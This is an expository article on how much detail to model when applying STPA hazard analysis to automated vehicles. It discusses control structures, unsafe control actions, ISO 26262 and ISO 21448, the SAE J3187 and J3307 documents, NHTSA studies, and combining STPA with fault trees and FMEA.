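# Choosing the abstraction level for STPA hazard analysis of automated vehicles

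## How STPA works and what an abstraction level is

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to look for ways a system could cause death, injury or other serious damage. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it, and aviation, defence and car companies now use it widely. Analysts first draw the system as a set of controllers, each of which sends commands to something and gets feedback from it. They then ask when each command could be dangerous.

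Drawing the control structure is the difficult part of applying STPA to an automated vehicle. Analysts can show everything that drives the car as a single box, or show the dozens of software modules and devices inside it. The amount of detail they show is the abstraction level of the analysis, and no accepted rule sets it.

### Accidents without a failure

Most older hazard analysis methods focus on failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take each part in turn and work out what would happen if it failed. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In the *STPA Handbook*, the main guide to STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that analyzing failures is no longer enough, because systems full of software can do harm even when every part works.

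One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to switch off its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs signalled touchdown, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The developers had started the software early to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up. Thomas (2025) notes in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* that the safety assessment had relied on failure-based methods and overlooked the missing requirement.

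In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) describes a similar case, the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. An automatic protection system had closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out. The system worked as designed, but it also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it.

Leveson describes safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. Unlike a machine's weight, it can't be calculated by measuring each part separately and adding up the results. Two sound aircraft can still collide, because safety also depends on the distance between them, which air traffic control maintains. STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents happen when a system's behaviour is inadequately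 controlled, whether because a part breaks or for one of many other reasons.

STPA's theory is more settled than its advantage over older methods in practice. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more. Leveson is more cautious about HAZOP, a method common in the process industry that searches for deviations from normal operation. She finds very few scientific comparisons between the two, and complains that the published ones often compare expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners.

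### The control loop

An STPA model consists of feedback loops. For example, when software keeps a car at a safe distance from the traffic ahead, the software is the controller and the car on its stretch of road is the controlled process. The controller issues a command, which STPA calls a "control action", such as to brake, and an actuator carries it out. Sensors return feedback such as the car's speed and the distance to the next vehicle. The controller uses that feedback to update its process model, its internal picture of the car and the surroundings, which might show that the car is travelling at 110 km/h and the lane is clear for 200 metres. A control algorithm then picks the next command.

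The algorithm chooses actions based on the process model, so if the model shows a clear lane where a lorry is standing, even a faultless algorithm will hold the car at speed. The Mars lander crashed because its process model showed that it had already landed. People have process models too, usually called mental models, so a driver or a manager can appear in the same diagram as a computer. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby four things any controller needs: a goal, the means to affect the process, the means to observe it, and a model of it.

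A control structure is made up of several control loops. By convention, commands point down and feedback points up, so a higher box has authority over the boxes beneath it. A box can be both a controller and a controlled process. An airliner's automation, for example, controls the aircraft's physical systems and takes commands from the crew. The arrows represent information rather than wires, and drawing a command does not imply that it will be followed. Later steps of the analysis look for ways a command could arrive late, garbled or not at all.

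### The four steps

STPA begins by identifying losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, above all death or injury. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as a vehicle not keeping a safe distance from obstacles. Separating the two limits the analysis to what designers can influence. For example, they can make the car keep a longer following distance on an icy road, though they cannot remove the ice. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint the system must satisfy, in this case that the vehicle must keep a safe distance from obstacles.

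In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to name components in hazards and to group the hazards once the list passes seven to ten. Hazards can still easily become too detailed. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) lists 176 hazards for a fully automated vehicle. One is that the vehicle receives wrong data from its model of the environment. This is a cause of a hazard by the handbook's definition, so it belongs in step four.

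Step two is the control structure. Here the analysts choose their boxes and arrows, and with them the abstraction level. (The handbook's own procedure starts with a few abstract boxes and adds detail later.)

In step three they take each command in the control structure and look for unsafe control actions, usually shortened to UCAs. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller does not give it when safety requires it;
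- the controller gives it when it is dangerous;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long.

A complete UCA names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. Thomas gives the example of a computer providing the shift-to-Park command while the vehicle is moving. The context, "while the vehicle is moving", is necessary because designers would not include a command that was always unsafe. Analysts record a UCA even if a safeguard would probably catch it, because STPA is a worst-case method.

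Step four looks for loss scenarios, which explain how a UCA could occur or how a safe command could fail to take effect. Thomas sorts them into four classes. In the first two, the controller gives an unsafe command, either despite having correct information or because its information was wrong or missing. In the other two, the command is safe, but either it does not reach the controlled process properly or the process does not respond to it as it should. Analysts first write these scenarios in abstract form, then refine them with whatever design information they have. Sensors and actuators often enter the analysis only at this point, so step four adds some detail even when the drawing from step two has very little.

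SAE's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), the first such standard, defines the terms and deliverables for each step. Vernacchia's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) lists an appendix on applying the steps by abstraction level.

### What is inside an automated vehicle

SAE, an engineering society that writes many of the car industry's standards, grades driving automation from SAE Level 0 (none) to SAE Level 5. At SAE Level 3, the system steers, accelerates, brakes and watches the road within set conditions, while a person stands ready to take over (Yang, Di and colleagues, *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas*). At SAE Level 4 the system does not need a person as a fallback, and at SAE Level 5 it is also not limited to set conditions. SAE calls the hardware and software that do the driving at SAE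 Level 3 and above an automated driving system (ADS), as quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026).

Most automated driving systems follow a similar sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scan the surroundings. Perception software finds vehicles, people and other objects in the data, and a fusion module combines the sensors' findings into one model of the environment. Localisation software works out where the vehicle is, using satellite positioning and detailed maps. Planning software picks a route, then a manoeuvre such as a lane change, then a trajectory, which is the exact path and speed for the next few seconds. Motion control turns the trajectory into requests to the actuators (the steering, brakes and engine). A driver interface alerts the person in the car when they need to take over and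 passes on their inputs. Some vehicles also have a link to a remote operator, who advises the system (remote assistance) or drives the vehicle (remote driving).

Automated driving architectures have no standard number of modules. *Txt2Sce* (2025) describes Autoware, an open-source driving system, as four core modules (perception, localisation, planning and control). Abdulkhaleq and colleagues use three groups (sense, plan and act) and put motion control under "plan". *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) splits the local part of planning into separate modules for behaviour, path and trajectory to explain where a remote operator interacts with it. Each division is reasonable for its purpose, so an analyst who decides to "follow the architecture" still has to choose a level of detail.

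### A constructed example: the highway vehicle

The following example is invented, but it resembles a hypothetical case in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2023). A carmaker sells a car with an SAE Level 3 function for motorways. It writes the fusion, planning and motion control software itself and buys the camera perception module from a supplier. The module contains a camera and software that turns its images into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from objects ahead. In this scenario, the car comes out of a dark tunnel into bright sun, and a lorry is standing in its lane.

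At vehicle level, the ADS is one box between the driver and the car, and it sends the car the command to brake. At system level, the braking function has five boxes: camera perception, fusion (which also receives radar data), planner, motion controller and brake system. At subsystem level, the analysts divide camera perception into an image sensor, an exposure controller, a neural network that detects objects, and a tracker that follows them from one image to the next. The exposure controller and image sensor form their own control loop, in which the controller sets how long the sensor gathers light and uses the brightness of the last image as feedback.

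| Abstraction level | What the drawing shows | A command in it | An unsafe control action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle | The ADS as one box | Brake | The ADS does not provide the brake command when a stationary vehicle is in the lane ahead |
| System | Camera perception, fusion, planner, motion controller, brake system | Follow this trajectory | The planner provides a constant-speed trajectory when a stationary vehicle is in the lane ahead |
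| Subsystem | The inside of the camera module | Set exposure time | The exposure controller shortens the exposure too late when the car leaves a tunnel |

All three entries can describe the same crash. The camera's exposure stays too long, the images turn white, and the network detects nothing, so the lorry is missing from its output to the object list. If the radar does not compensate, the planner's process model shows an empty lane and the car does not brake. But the entries lead to different requirements. An engineer can derive from the first that the car must brake for stationary vehicles, and from the last how many milliseconds the exposure controller has to adapt.

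In this drawing, the camera module gives no commands at system level. Its object list is feedback, so the analysts don't examine it in step three. They consider it only in step four, when they ask why the planner's model of the road was wrong.

Two ISO standards cover different causes of such a crash. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. If the exposure controller's circuit fails in the tunnel, ISO 26262 covers the crash. ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, and covers risk from a function that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. If the controller meets its specification but the specified response is too slow for tunnel exits, the crash is a SOTIF problem. STPA looks for both kinds of cause in one analysis, but it defines "hazard" differently from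 ISO 26262. A hazard in ISO 26262 comes only from malfunctioning behaviour, as Abdulkhaleq and colleagues point out, while in STPA a state can be a hazard whatever its cause.

### Detail, boundary and rank

An abstraction level describes only how much detail a drawing of the system shows. Nouri and colleagues number the levels from 0 to 2. At level 0, the ADS is a black box, which is a module drawn with only its inputs and outputs. At level 2, the drawing shows the smallest building blocks. A module drawn with its insides visible is a white box. These numbers are unrelated to SAE Levels, so a car at SAE Level 4 can have a level 0 drawing.

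An analysis also needs a boundary between the system and its surroundings, which is chosen separately from the abstraction level. Leveson and Thomas advise placing it around whatever the designers have some control over. The carmaker in the example could widen the boundary to include a remote support centre and still show the ADS as one box. The supplier could narrow it to the camera module and show that as one box too. In practice, narrow boundaries and fine detail tend to go together, which is probably why people confuse the boundary with the abstraction level. ISO 26262 uses the term "item" for what is inside the boundary, meaning the system or group of systems that delivers a function at vehicle level. Nouri and colleagues equate the item with what STPA calls the system. In the example, the item is the whole motorway function, and the camera module is only part of it.

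A controller's rank is its place in the chain of command, which is also different from its abstraction level. Yang and colleagues divide an ADS into a strategic controller that sets the goal of the trip, a tactical one that chooses manoeuvres, and an operational one that follows the trajectory. They call these hierarchical levels, but all three controllers appear in one diagram, and the strategic controller is not a more abstract version of the operational one. The driver of the highway vehicle outranks the ADS whether the diagram is coarse or detailed. The phrase "high-level" causes a good deal of confusion because it can mean either "abstract" or "in charge".

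### Refinement and decomposition

Analysts can get from a coarse drawing to a fine one in two ways. One is refinement, in which they replace an abstract box with its parts and keep the link to the original. Thomas calls this "zooming in". If the carmaker's team refines the camera module, the image sensor and the exposure controller appear inside the drawing of the whole car, which still shows the planner and the brakes. The team can then trace a late exposure command up to a missing brake command and on to the hazard.

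Decomposition means splitting the system into parts, analysing each part separately, and combining the results afterwards. For example, the supplier analyses the camera module, the carmaker analyses the rest, and a list of requirements connects the two analyses. The supplier's diagram of the inside of the module may look identical to the refined diagram, but it leaves out the car around the module.

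According to Leveson and Thomas, decomposition represents the whole system accurately only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and are not subject to feedback loops or other indirect interactions. It must also be enough to examine the parts' interactions in pairs. An automated car does not easily meet these conditions. When the highway vehicle brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera's view shifts, so braking affects the object list, which in turn affects braking. Evidence is needed to determine whether good requirements between carmaker and supplier can compensate for this.

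### What the choice of level fixes

The abstraction level determines which commands the analysts examine one by one, because step three covers only the control actions in the drawing. If the ADS is drawn as one box, a team will consider all four ways a brake command could be unsafe, but STPA doesn't require them to do the same for an exposure command, which the drawing omits.

This is not necessarily a loss. Leveson and Thomas consider a related mistake, in which analysts draw a command as feedback, and find that it does little harm because step four catches the same problem in a different way. A vehicle-level team could also reach the exposure controller in step four, by asking why the ADS did not register the lorry, then why the camera did not report it, then why the images were white. But the team gets there only if someone on it knows how cameras handle tunnel exits. With the finer drawing,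 every team has the exposure controller on its list of things to examine, along with many others that may reveal nothing useful.

The abstraction level also determines who can do the analysis. The carmaker's engineers can fill in the first two rows of the table from what they know about their own car. For the third, they need to know how a module works inside, but another company designed it and may regard the design as a trade secret. That supplier knows the exposure controller well but may never have seen the planner. Nouri and colleagues interviewed 14 industry safety experts, and 12 confirmed that carmakers and suppliers do not share all technical information with each other.

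## What standards and handbooks say about the level of analysis

Since at least 2016, researchers have pointed out that there is no rule for choosing the abstraction level. That year Mallya, Pantelic and colleagues, in *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 Compliant Process*, applied STPA to part of a plug-in hybrid car and checked the results against the requirements of ISO 26262. They found that STPA needed only modest additions, mainly for rating risk. But they also wrote that principles for performing STPA seemed to be lacking, for example on how to find an appropriate abstraction level for the control loop.

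Engineers now have far more formal guidance. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* lists a dozen documents that refer to STPA, in fields as different as nuclear power and medical devices. For cars, the main guidance is in ISO 21448, reports for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, and two SAE documents, J3187 and J3307. These explain at which level to state a hazard, but engineers still rely largely on judgement to decide how far to break down the control structure.

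### From the whole car to its battery

Mallya and colleagues studied a battery management system, which monitors and protects the car's rechargeable battery. They first drew a control structure for the entire vehicle, including the driver and the surroundings, to find hazards arising between components. They then drew a more detailed control structure that shows a battery control module and a battery monitoring module inside the system. Around the system are the battery pack, the hybrid powertrain controller and the contactors, which are the switches that connect the battery to the rest of the car.

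They refined the hazards in the same way. The vehicle-level hazard is that the car decelerates unintentionally, and the battery-level hazard is that the management system does not enable power when the car needs it. The battery-level hazard leads to the vehicle-level one when the combustion engine is unavailable and the car depends entirely on its battery. An engineer who looked only at the battery system would struggle to tell when a loss of power was dangerous.

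In step three, they examined the command to close the contactors. This command is unsafe if the battery control module sends it too late, so they derived a time limit for the module to respond to the powertrain controller but left the number of milliseconds open. In step four, they found, among other causes, that the module might lack the computing resources to process its signals in time. An engineer can use these links to trace a rear-end collision on a highway to insufficient processor capacity.

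The example is good evidence that STPA can work below vehicle level, at least when the analysts start from a drawing of the whole vehicle. It is less helpful for deciding how far down to take the analysis. Mallya and colleagues chose the components from the literature and with expert advice, but they don't explain why they stopped at modules.

Mallya and colleagues had just used STPA at two abstraction levels when they remarked on the missing principles. They were asking for help in choosing a level, which makes sense only if analysts can use STPA at more than one. Nouri and colleagues later took the remark as a sign that STPA may not suit all abstraction levels, which Mallya and colleagues never wrote. The misreading is odd, because Nouri and colleagues themselves want suppliers to use an adapted STPA on subsystems. It makes the published doubts about doing so look greater than they are.

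### Hazards at vehicle level, causes at any level

ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour "at the vehicle level" (ISO, 2022). The behaviour can result from a "functional insufficiency", meaning a gap in the specification or a limit on performance, in the whole vehicle or in one element, such as a sensor. If something in the traffic situation activates an insufficiency in an element, the element's output becomes inadequate. That output can make the vehicle behave hazardously, alone or together with inadequate outputs from other elements.

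The highway vehicle's crash at the tunnel exit fits this scheme. The bright light is the triggering condition, the slow exposure control is the insufficiency, and the object list without the lorry is the inadequate output. The hazardous behaviour is that the car doesn't brake. ISO also distinguishes an insufficiency that is dangerous by itself from one that is dangerous only in combination with others. The camera supplier can't tell which kind the slow exposure control is from the camera alone, because the answer depends on the car's other sensors. It is the first kind if the car relies only on its camera, and the second if the radar can detect the lorry that the camera misses.

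None of these definitions determines how detailed the control structure should be. ISO 21448 gives guidance on system analyses, including an STPA example, in Annex B, which is informative, so a company can comply without copying the example. Nouri and colleagues report that the example states its hazards and constraints at vehicle level, words the constraints like the safety goals of ISO 26262, and uses a partly modular control structure. Although ISO 21448 has a section on distributed development, they found no instructions for carrying out STPA across several abstraction levels or several companies. STPA was not designed for ISO 21448, as Ahlbrecht and colleagues note in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, so users have to match its terms to the standard's themselves.

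ISO 26262 prescribes levels for requirements. Engineers derive functional safety requirements from safety goals for the whole item, then technical safety requirements, then hardware and software requirements. Nouri and colleagues conclude that a company needs at least three levels of safety analysis to trace each requirement to its parent, and that an automated driving system can need more than five. This is a reasonable argument for analysing at several levels, but it doesn't specify which elements of the control structure to include at each level.

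ISO 26262 warns against excessive detail, though the warning concerns driving situations. Engineers using the standard combine a hazard with a situation and rate the combination by severity, how often the situation occurs (exposure), and how easily people can avoid harm (controllability). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how strict the safety measures must be.

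Mallya and colleagues rated unintended deceleration on a highway as ASIL C because the injuries could be life-threatening, highway driving takes up more than 10% of operating time, and at least 90% of drivers could usually avoid harm. *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 compliant process* (Mallya, 2015), the thesis behind the paper, describes these values as deliberately cautious examples.

ISO 26262 warns against "inappropriate lowering" of the ASIL, as Mallya and colleagues point out. This can happen when a team splits "driving on a highway" into dozens of narrower situations, such as driving on a highway at night in snow. Each one is rarer than highway driving as a whole, so its exposure rating can drop, and a drop of one level is enough to turn ASIL C into ASIL B without making the car any safer. The warning doesn't apply directly to control structures, because analysts don't rate their components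 by how often they occur.

### How NHTSA's analysts chose their level

The most explicit reasons for choosing a level of analysis come from a study for NHTSA, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020). They examined three commands in a generic SAE Level 3 highway system: adjust the car's position in the lane, change lanes at constant speed, and ask the driver to take over.

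The analysts chose to work with manoeuvres rather than individual steering and braking commands because a SOTIF analysis assumes that the system has no faults, so they expected the motion control software to translate each manoeuvre correctly. They also found it easier to see how a triggering event, such as misleading marks on the road, leads to an unsafe control action when they worked at manoeuvre level.

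The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. Software can be free of faults and still control the car badly on ice or in a crosswind, and ISO's 2022 definition of a performance insufficiency includes limited actuation. One might also expect a functional safety analysis, which does look for faults, to need the lower level. But Becker and colleagues compared their unsafe control actions with those from an earlier NHTSA project on lane centering and found that a common set could support both kinds of analysis. (The appendices to that project's report, NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), map the unsafe control actions to hazards.)

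The level also varied within the drawing. For the human driver, Becker and colleagues examined steering input and the positions of the accelerator and brake pedals, which are much finer commands than "change lanes". They don't discuss the difference, but it seems sensible, since a driver can interfere with a lane change just by touching the brake.

The analysts divided the highway system's controller into perception and path-planning algorithms only in step four, when they looked for causes. They then asked how each algorithm could contribute to an unsafe manoeuvre. For example, the algorithm that models the lane might mistake skid marks for lane lines, and the system would then steer away from the centre. The study produced 59 potential triggering events from limits of the sensors, algorithms and other parts of the system, and 22 from foreseeable misuse. A team can therefore start with three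 coarse commands and still reach much technical detail, though in this study the detail came partly from a detailed block diagram and a list of known sensor and algorithm limitations.

The two ISO standards differ in how much of this design information they need. Becker and colleagues note that an item definition under ISO 26262 doesn't have to specify any hardware or software technology, while a SOTIF analysis needs the types of sensor and a preliminary description of the main algorithms. Engineers may also have to repeat the SOTIF analysis once they select a specific camera or radar, because it can introduce new limitations. A level of abstraction that suits the concept phase may therefore be too coarse later in development.

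### SAE's recommended practice and standard

SAE's STPA task force began work on J3187 in 2018, believing it was writing a standard. Its members were not familiar with the difference between an SAE standard and an SAE recommended practice, according to *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* by the task force's chair, Vernacchia (2025). They published the material as a recommended practice first, then started on a standard.

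The first version of SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* (2022) was written for the car industry. It divides a car into vehicle, system and subsystem levels. SAE suggests older methods, such as fault tree analysis, for subsystems. Nouri and colleagues interpret the three levels as stages in which one team gradually adds detail, much as in the *STPA Handbook*. They found nothing on how a carmaker and a supplier should connect two separate analyses.

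In May 2023, SAE International widened the scope of J3187 from cars to any industry. That September it published separate appendices, including one on STPA and SOTIF and one on STPA and model-based systems engineering, the practice of designing a system around a shared digital model. The model-based systems engineering appendix takes its material from the 2022 text. In September 2025, Vernacchia listed two more appendices in preparation, on security engineering and medical devices, and neither topic concerns the choice of level.

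The standard, J3307, followed in March 2025. According to Vernacchia, J3307 covers "what" an STPA requires, and J3187 covers "how" to do it. Besides the deliverables, J3307 gives the objectives and general activities for every sub-step. A company can use J3307 to show a customer or regulator that it carried out STPA properly.

Appendix E of J3307 is titled "STPA steps applied based on abstraction level". SAE sells the standard, and only this title and the standard's general scope are public. The title suggests that the appendix explains how to adapt the four STPA steps to a given level. That would be useful, but a team could follow such instructions and still not know whether to model the camera module's internal parts.

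Vernacchia's task force used J1739, SAE's standard for FMEA, as the template for J3307. J1739 has a simple rule about levels: analysts can start at almost any level, but they have to connect it to the ones above. Mallya's thesis describes how they record a failure's effects on the next assembly up, on the final product and, when known, on the end customer.

More recent editions don't change what the standards say about the level of analysis. ISO's 2022 standard, which replaced its 2019 specification, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and clarified the hazard model. In June 2026, ISO still listed the 2022 first edition as the published one, and the March 2025 text of J3307 was still SAE's current revision.

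### Hazard or safety requirement

Car companies that use STPA also have to fit its results into the work that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 require, but the guidance conflicts on where unsafe control actions belong. Nouri and colleagues report that NHTSA's analysts and SAE's J3187 place them under hazard identification. Celik and colleagues, who applied STPA to machine-learning software that detects pedestrians, place them under the safety concept, where engineers turn safety goals into requirements for particular parts of the design.

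Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "system". The system in STPA corresponds to the item in ISO 26262, but in everyday automotive language a system, such as the brakes, is only one of several that make up a vehicle function. Two teams told to identify unsafe control actions "of the system" may therefore analyze different levels.

The difference is also clear when the highway vehicle brakes hard with the road ahead empty and a driver behind runs into it. The table shows this error at three levels of analysis, the last of which includes the components inside the brake system.

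| Source of the command | Unsafe control action | Where it fits in ISO 26262 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ADS | The ADS provides the brake command when the lane ahead is clear | Hazard identification |
| The motion controller | The motion controller provides a brake request when the trajectory calls for constant speed | Functional safety concept |
| The valve controller inside the brake system | The valve controller keeps the pressure valve open after the brake request has ended | Technical safety concept |

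The first entry is almost a hazard itself. Becker and colleagues quote a very similar hazard from ISO's 2019 specification, unintended activation of automatic emergency braking at a certain strength for a certain time. The second entry describes one part of the design. By the time a team reaches it, unwanted braking should already be on the hazard list, and the team needs a requirement for the motion controller, such as requesting the brakes only when the trajectory calls for it. The NHTSA and J3187 mapping is therefore right for the first entry, and Celik and colleagues' mapping for the other two.

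Nouri and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They accept the NHTSA and J3187 mapping only for commands that belong to the whole item, and object that both sources define their unsafe control actions for components or subsystems. However, the commands in the NHTSA study appear to meet this condition. Becker and colleagues call the study's controller a "control module", which may sound like a component, but its commands are manoeuvres of the entire highway function.

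A low-level command can still help identify hazards. Mallya and colleagues link the battery module's late command to the vehicle-level hazard of unintended deceleration, and note that making such links sometimes reveals hazards the team had missed. They then treat the time limit derived from the same command as a functional safety requirement. Nouri and colleagues similarly consider the hazard list incomplete if an unsafe control action doesn't lead to any hazard on it.

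Confusing a component's error with a vehicle-level hazard causes problems when the team assigns ASILs. To rate the motion controller's error as a hazard, engineers would have to give it a severity, but a brake request has no severity of its own. The harm depends on how hard the car brakes, for how long, and what is behind it. The team can assess these factors for unwanted braking by the whole car, and the motion controller's requirement then inherits the ASIL of the safety goal for that hazard.

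## The case for analysing the vehicle as a whole only

Some engineers argue that STPA should be applied only at vehicle level, because only the moving car can hurt anyone and a brake request has no severity of its own. They would draw the ADS as one box, place the driver, the carmaker, the regulator and other traffic around it, and use other methods to analyse everything inside it.

Their case has other support besides the definition of a hazard. As with the late command in the battery system, a team that can't see the whole car has trouble telling which signals matter. STPA is also particularly good at finding unsafe interactions, and around an automated vehicle many of these involve people and organisations. Inside a component, engineers already have familiar failure-based methods, some of which put numbers on risks, as STPA does not. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities*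 (2025), a guide from the German car industry association, tells teams that need a quantitative rating to add FMEA to their STPA.

The doctoral dissertation *Eignung und Anwendung der Gefahrenanalyse STPA zur Erarbeitung eines umfassenden Sicherheitsnachweises* (Kölln, 2023) describes the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 as an accident without a component failure. The test car detected a woman with a bicycle six seconds before the impact, but its software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It did not determine that the car had to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber's developers had barred the car from emergency braking in automated mode, to avoid jerky driving, and relied on the driver to step in, but the car gave the driver no warning. A vehicle-level control structure can include the developers' decision, the driver's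 role and the missing warning, while an analysis of the camera alone would leave out all three.

### From the legislature down to the brakes

Kölln applied STPA to two vehicles, one at SAE Level 4 with a licensed driver on board and one at Level 5 that carries only passengers. The legislature is at the top of the control structure and passes laws for the manufacturer and for an authority that certifies drivers. The lower levels contain the driver or passenger, the driver interface, the vehicle's control systems (drawn as one box), the actuators and the sensors. The surroundings and outside data sources have their own boxes, and the Level 5 vehicle also has a remote operator. Kölln left out the controllers inside the actuators.

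The analysis started from six losses and 13 hazards. For the SAE Level 4 vehicle, it produced 252 unsafe control actions and more than 270 requirements. Analysing both vehicles took about 560 hours, after about 593 hours of preparation and practice. Drawing the control structures took only about 22 of the 560 hours (4%), although Kölln notes that the results depend heavily on the control loops in those structures.

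Many of the requirements concern things that a component specification would be unlikely to cover. The car must take direction from police and ambulance crews, but not from people who merely look like them. It needs a way to show a pedestrian at a zebra crossing that it has detected them. It should not hand control to a driver who is out of practice, even if that driver has a licence. The driver should not always be able to override the SAE Level 4 car, because a driver who misunderstands what it is doing may intervene wrongly. This last requirement contradicted the law at the time.

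Kölln compared these results with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the ISO 26262 procedure in which engineers rate hazards and set safety goals. BMW had done the HARA for Urban Pilot, an SAE Level 4 or 5 driving function, using brainstorming, expert judgement and HAZOP. STPA covered most of BMW's safety goals and added topics such as software updates, the switch between driving modes and data exchange beyond the car. It missed the goal of limiting the car's speed during remote driving. Experts estimated that the HARA had taken considerably longer than the STPA.

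This is encouraging for STPA at vehicle level, but the comparison was loose. BMW's HARA was still at the pre-development stage and covered only functional safety, while the STPA also covered SOTIF and cybersecurity. Some of the extra topics were therefore outside the HARA's scope, though the three topics above also raised functional safety issues that it had missed. Kölln matched the two sets of requirements by judgement and didn't count the matches, because the requirements differed too much in wording and detail.

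### Why the benefits might fade with detail

Kölln advises drawing the system as coarsely as possible and as specifically as necessary. A drawing that is too coarse gives results that mean little, while one that is too fine narrows the analyst's view, so that hazards may be overlooked. Kölln writes that STPA becomes less incisive as the analyst splits the system more finely, and that it is not strong at the level of bits and bytes. STPA also has no way of ranking its findings, and much of the working time went into sorting them and removing contradictions. This problem would probably grow with each component the analyst adds to the drawing.

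*Comparison of the Results of the System Theoretic Process Analysis* (Kölln, Klicker and Schmidt, 2020) examines how the driver, legislature and manufacturer interact during a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car puts itself in the safest state it can reach. Nouri and colleagues summarise it as concluding that STPA is useful at vehicle level and that analysts don't fully exploit its advantages below that level. This is a firmer view than that of the dissertation, which describes a gradual decline, with no level at which STPA stops being useful.

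I𝗇 either form, the conclusion is a judgement based on work at vehicle level.

The dissertation includes no test of STPA inside a module. It compares STPA with BMW's HARA, which is also a vehicle-level method, so the comparison can't show whether FMEA works better than STPA inside a camera. The analysis included the police, the lawmakers and the software updates because Kölln drew a wide boundary. Analysts could keep that boundary and still show the planner and the camera as separate boxes.

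### The advice to hand over

The most authoritative support for changing methods comes from SAE International's J3187, which advises engineers to use older methods for subsystems. According to Nouri and colleagues, these include fault tree analysis and design FMEA. In a fault tree, engineers link possible causes with AND and OR gates, down to basic failures whose probabilities they can estimate. In a design FMEA, they rate each failure by its severity, its likelihood and the chance of detecting it.

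In *Hazard Analysis Methods for Software Safety Requirements Engineering* (2022), Tran and colleagues combine STPA with two other methods. Nouri and colleagues report that Tran's team found STPA effective at system level but possibly insufficient for subsystems and software, where engineers also need methods such as FMEA. This supports using several methods at the lower levels more than dropping STPA there, since STPA may be insufficient alone and still find problems that the other methods miss.

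VDA disagrees with the vehicle-only view. Its guide says that teams can apply STPA at any level, from the system down to individual components and interfaces, and that it suits control software and embedded systems especially well. The guide also warns that FMEA is limited in evaluating risks from software, and that carmakers still typically rely on methods designed for hardware. This weakens the argument that component engineers already have the methods they need, because much of what matters in a planner or a camera module is software. However, VDA gives no worked example of STPA on a component, so its view is also a judgement.

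It is also unclear whether the older methods take less time. VDA writes that documenting an STPA takes much longer than documenting a classical analysis. But Kölln calls FMEA time-consuming, because engineers have to examine many faults that would never make the system fail.

### From an unsafe command to a fault tree

Engineers need an unwanted event to start a fault tree from, and the method includes no way to find one. Kölln suggests taking the event from STPA and then using FMEA to cross-check the more detailed technical requirements.

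For the highway vehicle, the carmaker's team could start with the missing brake command. The unsafe control action becomes the top event, and its context becomes a condition that holds throughout the tree. A simplified version looks like this:

- The ADS does not provide the brake command when a stationary vehicle is in the lane ahead, because
  - the vehicle is missing from the fusion module's output, because
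    - the camera module fails AND the radar fails, OR
    - the network switch that carries data from both sensors fails, OR
    - the fusion module itself fails; OR
  - the planner fails; OR
  - the motion controller fails.

The team can now add probabilities. Suppose the camera module and the radar each fail on one trip in 10,000, and the network switch fails on one trip in a million. If the sensor failures are independent, the team can multiply their probabilities to find that both sensors fail on one trip in 100 million. The switch is then 100 times as likely to cause the top event as the double sensor failure, so the team should deal with it first. These numbers are invented, and a real car would detect and respond to many such failures, but the example illustrates a kind of ranking that the team could not get from STPA.

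The calculation accounts for the shared switch only if someone knows about it and includes it in the tree. Engineers call failures that arise from a shared cause like this common cause failures. Kölln considers them hard to find systematically with either STPA or the traditional methods, and says that finding them depends mainly on chance and the analyst's experience. VDA lists a separate common cause analysis, but analysts using it also have to choose an abstraction level. They lose track of the analysis if they include too much detail, and may overlook a shared cause if they include too little.

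The camera supplier works in the opposite direction. One line of its design FMEA might deal with an exposure controller stuck on a long exposure. The carmaker can enter the resulting empty object list in the tree as a failure of the camera module. FMEA examines one failure at a time, as Kölln points out, so the carmaker needs the tree to see what happens if the radar fails as well.

One tree does not cover everything in the STPA. If the ADS gives the brake command and the brakes don't respond, the top event above has not occurred, so the team needs a second tree. Unwanted braking needs a third. Nouri and colleagues would rather have suppliers use their adapted Sub-STPA, and object that a change of method leaves no systematic link between the carmaker's analysis and the supplier's. In this example the top event does provide a link, but someone has to update the trees whenever the STPA changes.

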